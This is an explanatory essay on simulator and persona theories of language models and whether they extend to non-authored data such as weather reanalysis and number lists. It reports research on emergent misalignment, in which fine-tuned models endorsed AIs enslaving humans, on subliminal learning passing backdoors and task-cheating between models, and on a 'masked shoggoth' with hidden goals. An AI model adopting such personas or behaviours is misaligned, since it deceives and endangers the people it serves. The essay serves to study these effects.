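# Whether simulator and persona theories of language models apply to models trained on data without authors

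## What the simulator and persona theories claim

A large language model is a neural network that developers first train to predict text and then, in most products, train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Simulator theory and persona theory are related accounts of what such a network learns. According to simulator theory, training on prediction yields a general rule for continuing text, and running this rule can imitate whatever might have produced the text, such as a physicist, an internet troll or a legal department. Persona theory adds that the helpful assistant in a commercial chatbot is one of the characters the network could already imitate, which later training selects and refines. Both accounts grew out of experience with text that people wrote. Developers now apply the same training method to data that nobody wrote, such as weather fields, engine telemetry, market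 orders and vehicle tracks, and it is not obvious how much of either theory applies there.

### Prediction, rollouts and post-training

Developers first cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They give the network the opening of a document, and it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. They then adjust the network's weights (the numbers that determine how it turns input into output) to reduce the loss, −log p(actual next token). The loss is small when the network gave the actual token a high probability, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. A network therefore gets the lowest average loss by matching frequencies. If "noon" follows "The ferry leaves at" in seven documents out of ten, the best prediction from those words alone gives "noon" a probability of 0.7. A network that gave "noon" a probability of 1 would have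 an infinite loss on the other three documents.

The probability of a whole document is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A network that predicts the next token also implicitly defines a distribution over entire documents. A user can draw a document from this distribution by sampling one token from the network's forecast, appending it to the context, and repeating with the next forecast. The result is called a rollout. Pre-training, the first stage of training, involves no rollouts, because the context is always real text and the network never receives its own output as input.

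A model with only this training is a base model. Given a question, a base model may answer it, as a chatbot would, or it may add more questions, since questions often come in lists. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on example dialogues in which the assistant replies well, and then usually apply reinforcement learning, a method that makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

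### A rule and the things it produces

In September 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, proposed the word "simulator" for any model that learns by self-supervised prediction, in which the correct answers come from the data itself. The definition covers any kind of data, including sentences, code, pixels and game states. Janus argued that the usual categories for AI systems fit base models badly. A base model is not an agent in the ordinary sense, because its training never rewarded it for bringing about any outcome. Nor is it an oracle, a system built to give true answers, because predicting human text well includes predicting human errors.

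A simulacrum is anything that appears in the sequences a simulator produces, such as a speaker, a plot or a storm. It relates to the simulator roughly as an object relates to the laws of physics that govern it. Many puzzles about "the model" come from confusing the simulator with its simulacra. Suppose a rollout contains a student who fails an algebra test. The test measures only that student, and a different prompt might have produced one who passed, so the result gives only a lower bound on what the simulator can produce. The question of whether a base model has goals can likewise be about the simulator or about a simulacrum. A smuggler in a story can have goals, and these may be opposed to those of a customs officer in the next paragraph, but the simulator isn't biased towards either character's goals.

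Janus concluded from this that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goals, at any level of competence up to the limit of the model's own ability, and can simulate things without goals equally well. Pre-training also doesn't reward the model for steering text towards passages that are easy to predict, because it scores each prediction against a fixed document and never scores its consequences.

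Simulator theory describes an ideal that real networks only approximate, as janus acknowledged. A few pages of text leave out most of what caused them, and several rules may fit the training data equally well but give different predictions on unfamiliar input. The theory also explains little about post-training, which persona theory addresses.

### The Assistant as a selected character

*Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper on which part of a language model, if any, could count as a mind, traces a line of thought from the simulator framework through a wave of experiments to the persona selection model. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) named the persona selection model and gave its standard statement in *The Persona Selection Model*, but they credit janus and several others with the underlying idea. They claim that pre-training teaches a network to simulate a wide range of personas,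 drawn from the real people, fictional characters and AI systems in its data. They also claim that post-training then refines the network's picture of one persona, the Assistant, and that users deal mainly with the Assistant.

A persona is a simulacrum with a psychology. To continue a story in which a woman asks a former colleague for a reference, and the colleague secretly wants the same job, a network must in some form represent what each of them wants and believes. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona more precisely as the set of hidden characteristics that persist across one speaker's documents. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends can still have a single persona, provided that the persona and the situation together predict the behaviour. Because these characteristics persist, what the network infers about a speaker from the first page helps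 it predict the tenth.

In the second claim, Marks and colleagues hold that post-training leaves a distribution over possible Assistants rather than one coherent character, and that the conversation narrows this distribution further. They also allow that post-training can teach new skills, such as the syntax for calling an external tool. The network then learns that the Assistant knows this syntax.

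Marks and colleagues leave open how much of the system's behaviour the Assistant explains, and especially whether it is the only source of agency, meaning preferences about the future and actions chosen to realise them. At one extreme, the network is a "masked shoggoth", named after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, with alien goals of its own, and it plays the Assistant only while that serves those goals. At the other extreme, the network is a neutral engine that runs characters, like an operating system, and all agency belongs to the characters. In between, the network might contain a learned router that switches between personas, for instance whenever the user seems bored. Such a system would pursue engagement even if none of its personas had that aim. Marks and colleagues see two reasons to expect the Assistant to explain most of the behaviour. Post-training may teach little that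 is fundamentally new, and reusing the machinery for personas is an easy way to fit the training dialogues. They expect the first reason to weaken as post-training grows, and are unsure about the second, which might fail in very unfamiliar settings, such as industrial sensor data.

### Evidence from language models

The best-known evidence is emergent misalignment. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o, training it further on a small dataset of 6,000 coding requests and answers that contained security holes without mentioning them. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of selected questions unrelated to code, asserting for example that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers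 to these questions, while a fine-tuned version of the later GPT-4.1 did so about 50% of the time. In a control experiment, the training examples contained the same code, but the user asked for the vulnerabilities, for example for teaching purposes. No comparable misalignment appeared.

Persona theory easily explains the contrast. People who slip security holes into a stranger's code without being asked tend to be malicious or at least contemptuous, while people who provide them for a class are being helpful. The training examples are therefore evidence of what kind of person is answering.

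Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for that information inside the network. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features, to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. Of some 2.1 million features, the one that controlled misalignment most strongly was a feature they named "toxic persona", which activates on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary pre-training text. Steering the original model by adding the feature's direction to its activity made it misaligned, and steering the fine-tuned models by subtracting that direction suppressed their misalignment.

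A simpler technique, described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), needs no autoencoder. Researchers collect a model's activity when it displays a trait and when it does not, average each set, and subtract the second average from the first. The difference is a persona vector, which they can add to the model's activity to strengthen the trait or subtract to weaken it. Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), they also found that how far a model moves along such a vector during fine-tuning correlates strongly with how much of the trait it later shows.

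To find out where the Assistant lies among other characters, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three openly available models play 275 roles and recorded the average activity for each. Between 4 and 19 dimensions, depending on the model, captured 70% of the variation among roles. The largest dimension ran from figures such as ghosts and bards to reviewers and consultants, with the default Assistant almost at the consultants' end. Much of this arrangement seems to predate post-training. When the researchers pushed base models' activity in the Assistant's direction, completions of phrases like "My job is to" described therapists and consultants more often and religious callings less often. The models did not stay firmly in the Assistant role, and emotional conversations and philosophical ones about AI moved all three away from it. The persona dimensions also accounted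 for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activity during ordinary chat replies, so much of the network's activity while the Assistant speaks concerns something other than character.

### Selection as a shift of weight

One formula covers both theories. Let z stand for the hidden source of a text, for instance the kind of person who is writing. Then

p(next | context) = Σ_z p(z | context) · p(next | context, z)

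The first factor is the weight that the context gives to each possible source, and the second is what that source would produce next. *R²A* (2026), which develops a method for persona control, writes the same formula as an integral and calls the two factors persona selection and persona realization. The formula is an identity of probability theory that holds however z is defined, so it proves nothing by itself. The empirical claim is that a network's internal activity tracks something like these weights, and that the values of z are characters.

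An example with invented numbers illustrates how selection works. Suppose there are two possible advisers. On any subject, the careful one gives harmful advice 1% of the time and the reckless one 60% of the time. At first the careful adviser has weight 0.95 and the reckless one 0.05, so the chance of harmful advice is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.60, or about 4%. Now suppose the context contains one piece of harmful advice about car repair. By Bayes' rule, the reckless adviser's weight rises to 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.0095), or about 0.76. The chance of harmful advice on the next question, which may be about medicine, rises to about 46% because the weights have changed, although each adviser gives harmful advice at the same rate as before.

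Something like this seems to happen as a model reads. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) describes a test where a model under its ordinary prompt read text it had earlier produced in another role. The model gave the opening tokens very low probability. Over the next several dozen tokens, the probabilities rose towards the level seen when the prompt named the right role from the start. The paper interprets this rise as weight moving from the Assistant to the role, but calls that interpretation speculative.

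Prompting shifts the weights for the length of one conversation. On the view of fine-tuning as conditioning, training shifts them for good. Each training example, an input x with a desired output y, counts as evidence about the source, and after n examples the weights are

p(z | examples) ∝ p(z) · p(y₁ | x₁, z) · … · p(yₙ | xₙ, z)

Fine-tuning gives more weight to sources that would have given the trained answers and less to the rest. Wang and colleagues found that training on a few hundred benign examples restored a misaligned model, even when the examples came from an unrelated domain. This result fits the idea that the careful character had only lost weight, because rebuilding a character from nothing should take longer. However, the strict form of this view treats a fine-tuned model as a pure predictor with altered weights, which Marks and colleagues think is too strong. Some internal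 features exist only in post-trained models, and in a coin-flip experiment the Assistant's preferences showed up in text outside its replies.

A rival explanation is that fine-tuning may just push on whatever directions help with the narrow task, some of which happen to govern other behaviour too. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested the two accounts in a model with 14 billion parameters. Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf had the model read identical answers after prompts that described the speaker as reckless or careful, and extracted the directions in which its activity differed. Blocking those directions during fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random ones had no effect. Adding them to the model without harmful fine-tuning produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers. The structure therefore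 existed before the harmful fine-tuning, which favours conditioning. But the blocking also abolished the narrow behaviour that the fine-tuning was meant to teach. The model had also already been through post-training, so the experiment cannot show that the structure came from pre-training.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced the features behind misalignment to web documents about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably make models misaligned, although question-and-answer pairs with the same content did. By contrast, *Story Imprinting* (2026) found that third-person stories about human characters can pass those characters' traits to the Assistant. The two findings may be compatible if the effect depends on how closely a character resembles the Assistant. A story about a helpful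 person with an odd habit is some evidence about a helpful Assistant, while a story about a warlord is evidence mostly about warlords. If so, a training example's effect depends on whom the network takes it to describe, which the formula does not specify.

### Four conditions

Simulator theory requires only that the data come from a process with regularities to learn. Persona selection requires more. The four conditions below, which are this reference's own analysis, describe what must be true for picking one character to change how a system behaves in general.

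1. Many different agents produced the data. With only one source, or with sources that are not agents, z may still take several values, but none of them is a character to choose.

2. Predicting the data well requires representing the agents' traits. A network has no use for a writer's honesty or temper if the last few symbols already determine the next one as well as anything could. The traits would then be facts about the world that the network never had to learn.

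3. Traits come in bundles, so that selecting one brings others. In the calculation above, bad advice on cars raised the chance of bad advice on medicine only because a single z governed both. Had recklessness about cars been independent of recklessness about health, the second figure would have stayed at 4%. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) gives some measure of the bundling in language models: as fine-tuning makes a persona more frequent within the training domain, its frequency in other domains often rises along a regular curve.

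4. The output is the agent's own words or acts. A chat model's output is the Assistant's reply, so selecting a kind Assistant yields kind replies. If the output were instead a quantity that agents merely influence, such as tomorrow's electricity demand in a town, then selecting kind townspeople would alter the forecast without making the system itself any kinder.

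## What it means for data to have no author

The four conditions concern what agents contribute to a dataset, and agents can contribute in several ways. When a woman drives to work with a phone in her bag, the phone records a track of her positions. She caused the track but didn't write it, and engineers at an app company decided how often the phone would log a position. Calling data "non-authored" means only that nobody wrote them, though agents may have caused them or decided how to record them.

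### Author, cause and recorder

An author chooses symbols to say something. A cause is an agent whose acts leave a record. A recorder decides what to measure, where and how often to measure it, and how to clean the results. A diarist is all three. Data are non-authored if nobody chose their symbols in order to say something. Non-authored data are also trace data if agents caused them while pursuing their own aims.

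Paul Grice's *Meaning* (1957) explains what "saying something" involves. Spots on the skin can mean measles, but only if the patient has measles. Three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full, even when the conductor is mistaken. The difference is that somebody meant something by the rings. On Grice's account, people mean something when they intend to affect an audience by getting it to recognise that very intention. A photograph of a man's wife in another man's arms would trouble him just as much whether someone showed it to him or he came across it by accident. A drawing of the same scene would trouble him only if he thought that the person who drew it was trying to tell him something.

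Most recorded data are like the photograph. A temperature log is evidence about the weather whether or not anyone wanted a reader to see it. Many instruments do display their readings in conventional symbols, and *Natural Meaning for Natural Language* argues that such instruments blur Grice's distinction. The definition of non-authored data avoids most of this difficulty, because nobody chose a thermometer's reading of 21 rather than 22, even though an engineer chose the digits and the unit on its display.

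Copyright law draws a similar distinction. In *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc.* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a publisher that had copied listings from a Kansas telephone company's directory, and held that facts do not originate in an act of authorship. Census takers, for example, copy population figures from the world around them. A compiler can still be the author of an original selection or arrangement, but listing every subscriber in alphabetical order does not qualify. The publisher's directory shared 1,309 listings with the telephone company's, including four fictitious entries that the company had planted to detect copying. Those four entries had an author, because somebody had invented them for readers to take as true, even though they looked just like the genuine ones.

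| Data | Author | Agents as cause | Recorder | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay | The writer | The writer | Whoever collects it | Authored |
| Computer code | The programmer | The programmer | Whoever collects it | Authored |
| Chess record | None | The two players | The players or an arbiter | Trace |
| GPS tracks | None | Drivers and walkers | The maker of the device or app | Trace |
| Market orders | None, with a qualification | Traders and their programs | The exchange | Trace |
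| Heart-rate trace | None | The wearer, indirectly | The maker of the monitor | Partly trace |
| Genome | None | None, or breeders | The sequencing laboratory | Usually no agents as cause |
| Telescope image | None | None | The astronomers | No agents as cause |
| Temperature series | None | Hardly any | The weather service | No agents as cause |

Market orders fit their row least well. An order to sell is an instruction to an exchange, and Grice counts instructions among the things people can mean. But a trader picks a price and a quantity to get a good trade, and would often prefer other traders to learn nothing from the order. Nobody wrote the order flow as a whole, which mixes the orders of many hidden traders. Chess moves are just as deliberate and have standard symbols, but players choose them to win.

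The recorder's choices also affect what a network can learn. If an observer reads a thermometer only at nine in the morning and rounds to whole degrees, a network trained on the log will predict whole degrees and learn nothing about afternoon temperatures. The text around the data matters too, since the same log may reach a language model inside a web page that somebody wrote.

### Weather data made with a physics model

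The recorder of weather data does much more than read instruments. Many AI weather models train on ERA5, a dataset from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). ERA5 is a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that gives a value for every cell of a global grid. Instruments cover the globe unevenly, so ECMWF fills the gaps with a physics model. Each step begins with a forecast made from the previous step's result (Hoffman, Privé and Bourassa, 2017, *Comments on "Reanalyses and Observations"*). ECMWF then corrects the forecast using observations.

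A simple version with invented numbers illustrates the correction. Suppose the forecast for a cell is 12 °C with an error variance of 1, and a thermometer there reads 14 °C with an error variance of 3. The forecast is the more reliable of the two, so the estimate moves only a quarter of the way towards the reading:

12 + [1 / (1 + 3)] · (14 − 12) = 12.5 °C

If a neighbouring cell has no thermometer but its forecast error has a covariance of 0.5 with the first cell's, its estimate also rises, by (0.5 / 4) · 2 = 0.25 °C. In this way the error covariances and the physics model spread information from places with instruments to places without them, as ECMWF's *Reanalysis* explains. ECMWF's system takes in around 800 million observations a day, but some quantities depend almost entirely on the model. The American Meteorological Society (2024) gives soil moisture as an example of a field with hardly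 any direct observations.

People wrote the physics model, and its code expresses their view of how air moves, but nobody chose 12.5 for that cell. The code relates to the value much as a thermometer's design relates to its reading, so reanalysis data still have no author. In *Reanalyses and Observations* (2016), the philosopher Wendy Parker considered four ways such data might differ from ordinary measurements, including their use of inference and their reliance on forecasts. She judged that the most important difference is how well their errors and uncertainties are understood, and concluded that the differences are "not as deep as one might think".

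The recorder's theory matters a great deal for a network trained on these data, however, because ECMWF's equations helped to produce every cell. The network can learn some of the equations' regularities from the reanalysis, so accurate predictions of ERA5 don't show that it could have found the same regularities in raw measurements. Researchers have also tried building a reanalysis with machine learning driven by observations. Meteorological Technology International reports that its errors for upper-level winds were close to ERA5's, but that it made dry regions such as the poles too humid.

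### Numbers that carry traits

Lists of numbers from a language model pose a different problem, because they look like noise but can still pass on a character's preferences. Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers give a "teacher" model a standing instruction, such as "You love owls", and ask it to continue short sequences of numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything but numbers. In the original experiments, this filter removed 23% to 38% of the number data, according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026). The researchers then fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the remaining sequences. The student never receives the instruction about owls, but it often names the owl when asked for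 its favourite animal.

The size of the effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats. When training could change all the weights, the student named the cat 3% of the time. When they restricted the change in each weight matrix to a single direction, it did so 87% of the time. The effect also varies between models. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud's team found it for only four animals in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. Students can also acquire more than preferences. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), they acquired a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off), better letter counting, and a tendency to cheat on tasks, though small changes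 to the set-up could weaken the effect.

Cloud and colleagues mostly failed to pass traits between different models, and they offered a mathematical explanation, which Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise. A simplified version takes only a few lines. Let Δ be the small change in weights that turns the shared starting model into the teacher, and let J describe how the output for some input responds to small changes in weights. The teacher's output then differs from the starting model's by about JΔ. A student that takes one small training step towards the teacher's output changes its weights by a positive multiple of JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this change and Δ is a positive multiple of

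Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at worst neither towards nor away from it, whatever the input is about. This guarantee does not hold for a student with different starting weights, because its J is different.

In most experiments, an instruction gives the teacher its trait without changing its weights. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the instruction acts much like steering the teacher in a single direction. Training on the teacher's numbers shifted the student's activity in a similar direction, and undoing this shift removed more than half of the trait-related behaviour. The direction for a trait also helped to predict numbers from the model it came from, but a direction taken from OLMo made predictions of Qwen's numbers worse. This would explain why a trait seldom passes from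 one model to another.

Teacher and student don't strictly need to start from the same model, though. Tang and colleagues tested small models from the Pythia family. When teacher and student started from the same model, 97% of students gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did, with a median gain of 35 percentage points among those students. When the initial weights and the order of the training data both differed, 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points. The signal could also be very simple. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with independent random draws that matched only how often the teacher had put each number first. These lists kept 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo.

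Researchers still disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues called it an artifact of low-rank training, the restricted kind of fine-tuning that gave the 87% figure. Feng and colleagues attributed part of that conclusion to learning rates that hadn't been tuned for each setting, and Tang and colleagues obtained the effect while training all the weights of a small model. Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depends on context. A student trained on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers mentioned wolves in 50% of answers under the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% without one, close to the untrained model's 9%.

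It is also unclear how much of a character the numbers carry. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) compared teachers that loved cats with teachers that hated them. When asked which animal they loved, students of the cat-lovers named a cat in 42% of answers and students of the cat-haters in 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. The teacher's attitude did matter for the colour crimson, which students named as a favourite in 65% of answers after a loving teacher and 3% after a hating one. In at least some cases, then, the numbers transmit a topic rather than an attitude towards it.

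In Grice's terms, the numbers indicate the owl preference as spots indicate measles. The teacher produced them on request, but nobody chose them to say anything about owls, so in that respect they have no author. They can still shift a student's preferences. The student already had most of what it needed for this, because it could represent owls and a liking for them. Tang and colleagues found that students acquired little from such lists early in pre-training, and that the effect rose sharply later. The experiments therefore give no reason to expect that a network trained from scratch on number lists would come to prefer owls. They do show that inspecting a dataset may not reveal whether it carries a character's traits, so anyone who wants to know has to find out where the data came from.

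### A test for agents and devices

Where the origin of a sequence is unknown, one can ask whether an agent explains it better than a mechanism does. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this question into a calculation. They observe a system that receives inputs x and produces outputs y. A device is a rule that maps the history of inputs and outputs directly to probabilities for the next output. An agent is described by a goal u, together with the assumption that it usually takes one of the best available actions towards that goal. Each class is a weighted average over its members:

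M_device(y | x) = Σ_d w_d · p_d(y | x)

M_agent(y | x) = Σ_u w_u · p_u(y | x)

If both classes start with a probability of one half, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | x, y) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

Their test case is a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device can react only to what is in front of it and to its own last move, while an agent has the goal of reaching one of the balloons. In one run, the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon. The negative log-likelihood, which is lower for better explanations, was 11.31 for the agent class and 18.16 for the device class. The difference of 6.85 gives odds of about 940 to 1 (e^6.85) in favour of an agent. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the scores were 37.48 for an agent and 18.01 for a device, which favours the device by more than 100 million to 1.

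Other cases have no clear answer. A thermostat can be described as a device that switches the heating on below a set temperature, or as an agent that wants the room to stay near that temperature. The two descriptions are about equally simple. For 100 random moves, the test gave a probability of 0.92 to a device and 0.08 to an agent, but neither class explained the moves well. They scored 141.64 and 144.11, where lower is better, while guessing each of the four directions with equal probability would have scored 100 · ln 4, or about 138.6. The test can only show which of its two classes does better. A list of numbers from an owl-loving language model might well give a similar result to the random moves, since the choice of numbers does not visibly serve a preference for owls.

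The result also depends on which agents the test allows. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. An agent with a single fixed goal scored 92.14 and lost to a device that scored 64.49 (lower is better), but an agent that could change goals scored 30.30 and beat the device. Allowing more kinds of device can also weaken the case for an agent. If the devices include every computable rule, and the prior ignores how long a rule takes to run, some device can compute what a goal-seeker would do, so the advantage of the agent explanation can never exceed a fixed amount.

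Even a clear result shows only what caused a sequence. A chess record could count as the work of agents although it has no author, so the test can help to separate trace data from other non-authored data, but it can't identify authored data. *Discovering Agents* proposes a different criterion, which is whether a system would adapt if its actions had different effects. If somebody rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would carry on as before, so it isn't an agent by itself. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. Applying this criterion usually requires an experiment or knowledge of how the system came about, and a log of past behaviour may provide neither.

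## The comparison with physics, applied to physical measurements

A log of past behaviour may not reveal whether an agent produced it, but this doesn't matter for simulator theory, because janus's definition of a simulator covers predictors of any kind of data, including weather fields and engine temperatures. Janus compared what such a predictor learns to the laws of physics. This comparison is an analogy for text, but it might hold almost literally for a weather model, because the atmosphere obeys equations of motion and sentences don't.

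### From a scoring rule to a law

The argument starts with proper scoring rules, which are ways of scoring forecasts that give the best average score to a forecaster who reports the true probabilities. The loss used for language models is one of them. If p(x) is the true probability of outcome x under the present conditions, and q(x) is the network's forecast, the average loss is

−Σ p(x) log q(x) = −Σ p(x) log p(x) + Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

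The first term on the right measures randomness that no forecaster can remove. The second is never negative and is zero only when q = p, so training pushes the network towards the true probabilities.

Suppose that in some town rain follows a rainy day with probability 0.6 and a dry day with probability 0.2, and that nothing else affects the chance of rain. The best possible predictor gives these two probabilities. They are also the rule that generated the town's weather record, so anyone who has the predictor can run it forward to simulate new weeks of weather. In a long rollout, rainy spells begin and end while the rule stays the same. About one day in three is rainy and the spells last 2.5 days on average, although neither figure appears in the rule.

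With unlimited records from every possible starting condition, one could find the rule by counting how often each outcome followed each condition. According to janus, the laws of physics hold the same information as a table of those counts, in a much shorter form. A wrong guess at the law still yields a simulation, but one that differs systematically from reality. If a network had learned 0.5 where the town's true figure is 0.6, its simulated weeks would look plausible, but its rainy spells would average two days, unlike the town's.

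Janus called the goal of matching the transition probabilities of the process that produced the data the "simulation objective". Strictly, the term applies only to models trained with a proper scoring rule on one step at a time.

### How GraphCast makes a forecast

*GraphCast* (2022) describes a weather model of the same name that Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues trained at Google on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017. The model represents the world's weather at one moment on a grid with cells about 28 km wide at the equator. Each of the roughly one million grid points has five values for the surface and six, such as temperature and wind, at each of 37 pressure levels, for a total of 227. The weather at one moment is therefore a list of about 236 million numbers.

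The network receives the present state and the state six hours earlier, and computes the change over the next six hours:

Xₜ₊₁ = Xₜ + f(Xₜ, Xₜ₋₁)

The function f has three stages. An encoder first transfers information from the grid to a mesh of 40,962 points spread evenly over the globe, because the points of a latitude-longitude grid crowd together at the poles. The mesh points then exchange information with their neighbours in 16 rounds. Short links carry local influences and long ones connect distant regions, as *Performance Evaluation of GraphCast for Medium-Range Weather Forecasting over Brazil* (2026) explains. A decoder then maps the result back to the grid. The new state and the one before it serve as the next input, and forty repetitions give a ten-day forecast in under a minute.

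These forecasts were more accurate than HRES, the leading physics-based forecast from ECMWF, on 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, height and lead time. They also contained tropical cyclones. GraphCast has no variable for cyclones, so Lam's team found them by running a separate tracking program on the predicted winds and pressures. For storms between 2018 and 2021, the resulting tracks had a lower median error than those from HRES. In janus's terms, the cyclones are simulacra, and the function f is the rule that governs them.

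The sizes of GraphCast and its training data are also relevant to janus's remark about compression. At four states a day, the training period contains about 57,000 states. GraphCast has 36.7 million weights, fewer than the number of values in a single state, so it cannot have memorised the archive as a table. It must apply the same regularities in many places and on many dates. Finding out whether these regularities are the true laws requires separate tests.

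However, GraphCast's training departs from the strict simulation objective in two ways. One is that the loss is the squared error of a single forecast, which is lowest when the forecast m equals the mean of the possible outcomes y:

E[(y − m)²] = Var(y) + (E[y] − m)²

If rain in the imaginary town is recorded as 1 and no rain as 0, a network with this loss would output 0.6 after a rainy day. If that 0.6 were fed back in, and the network interpolated between its answers for dry and rainy days, the next outputs would be 0.44 and 0.376, and later ones would settle at one third. The forecast would then be a series of one-third-rainy days, which the town never has. GraphCast has a milder version of this problem, as its fields become smoother than real weather at longer lead times. Lam and colleagues interpret this smoothing as an expression of uncertainty. The equations behind HRES don't produce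 it. To check whether blurring explained GraphCast's advantage, the team smoothed both sets of forecasts by the amount that minimised each set's error, and GraphCast still did better on 88% of the targets.

The other departure is that GraphCast produced rollouts during training. Lam's team first scored it on one step and eventually on twelve, or three days, with its own predictions as input. Training therefore adjusted the first step partly to improve the twelfth, so janus's point that training ignores the consequences of a prediction does not apply to GraphCast. A prediction can affect only the rest of the forecast, because the ERA5 states used for scoring are fixed. GraphCast is not rewarded for making the weather easier to predict, but it may score better by predicting early states that are easy for it to continue. Longer training rollouts improved the later days of the forecasts but also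 made them blurrier.

### Where the comparison is strained

Physicists who know a system's complete state and its laws can work out what happens next, at least in principle. A page of text falls far short of a complete state, since it leaves out most of what caused it. GraphCast's input comes much closer, but it too has gaps. Sea temperature and soil moisture are not among its weather variables, and a whole thundercloud can fit inside one cell. Two atmospheres could therefore agree in all 236 million numbers and still develop differently. If h stands for everything the grid leaves out, the best forecast from a state x is an average over h:

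p(next | x) = Σ_h p(h | x) · p(next | x, h)

This is the same formula that described a hidden source of text, with fine-scale weather in place of a writer. It implies that the best rule for the grid would be probabilistic even if the atmosphere were perfectly deterministic. A second input state helps a little, because the change between the two states gives some information about what the grid omits.

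Measurement noise also makes predicting readings different from simulating the physics behind them. Suppose a thermometer in a tank of constant but unknown temperature makes independent errors with a variance of 1. If a network predicts that the next reading will equal the last one, its average squared error is 2. If it predicts the mean of the last ten readings, the error falls to 1.1, and no method can get below 1. The best predictor therefore needs a memory of past readings, although simulating the tank, where nothing changes, needs none. ECMWF's reanalysis removes some measurement noise before a weather model receives the data. An engine log doesn't go through that step, and a single sensor may report one number about a machine with thousands of parts, so its readings can leave out nearly as much of what caused them as a page of text does.

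The comparison with physics is also strained because a language model's weights hold particular facts, such as the capital of France, together with general rules, such as those of grammar. In physics, the laws contain no facts about particular places or people, and a student's knowledge of algebra is part of the state of the student's brain. Janus accepted that laws and states play different roles in the two cases. The same mixing can happen in a weather model. GraphCast doesn't receive the water temperature of the Gulf of Mexico, so it must infer it from the air above or rely on what its weights contain about that region. A physicist would count that temperature as part of the present state, because it can change.

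This mixing becomes a practical problem when the climate changes. The laws of physics will be the same in 2050 as in 1979, but the air will contain more carbon dioxide, which is part of h. As carbon dioxide rises, p(h | x) changes, and so does the best rule for the grid. The network has learned a rule that fits the hidden conditions of its training years. Lam's team tested GraphCast on data from 2018 onward, right after the training period, so its success there is only weak evidence of how well it would forecast in a much warmer world.

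### Six criteria, three forecasters

A table in Janus's post also compares GPT, the family of language models on which the theory is based, with various "quasi-simulators" on six properties. GPT has all six, and so does the transition function in model-based reinforcement learning. This function is a network that predicts how an agent's surroundings will change, so it is the closest thing in the table to a weather model. Janus considered the category's boundaries fuzzy, so a system can lack one of the properties and still belong to it.

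GenCast, a more recent forecaster than GraphCast and also from Google DeepMind, is a diffusion model. It starts with random noise and refines it in stages into one possible state of the weather twelve hours ahead, guided by the two previous states. Different starting noise produces a different forecast. Like GraphCast, it is trained with squared error, but it learns to remove noise of many strengths. The best answer at each strength is still an average, but together these averages determine the entire distribution of next states. An ideally trained GenCast would therefore match the transition probabilities, although janus put a question mark against diffusion models on this point.

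Chronos-2, a time-series foundation model that Amazon released in 2025, is pre-trained on many unrelated series so that it can forecast new ones without further training. For each future time step it forecasts, it gives a set of quantiles, such as the value that the reading has a 10% chance of falling below. These quantiles do not define a distribution over whole sequences, because quantiles for Monday and for Tuesday cannot be used to tell whether a hot Monday makes a hot Tuesday more likely.

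| Property | GraphCast | GenCast | Chronos-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers come from the data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training favours the true transition probabilities | No, only their mean | Yes, in the ideal case | Partly, for each moment separately |
| Generates rollouts | Yes | Yes | Not within a window, which it forecasts in one go |
| Is distinct from the things it simulates | Yes | Yes | Yes |
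| Gives probabilities or random samples | No | Yes | Yes |
| Treats its input as partial evidence | To a small degree | To a small degree | Yes |

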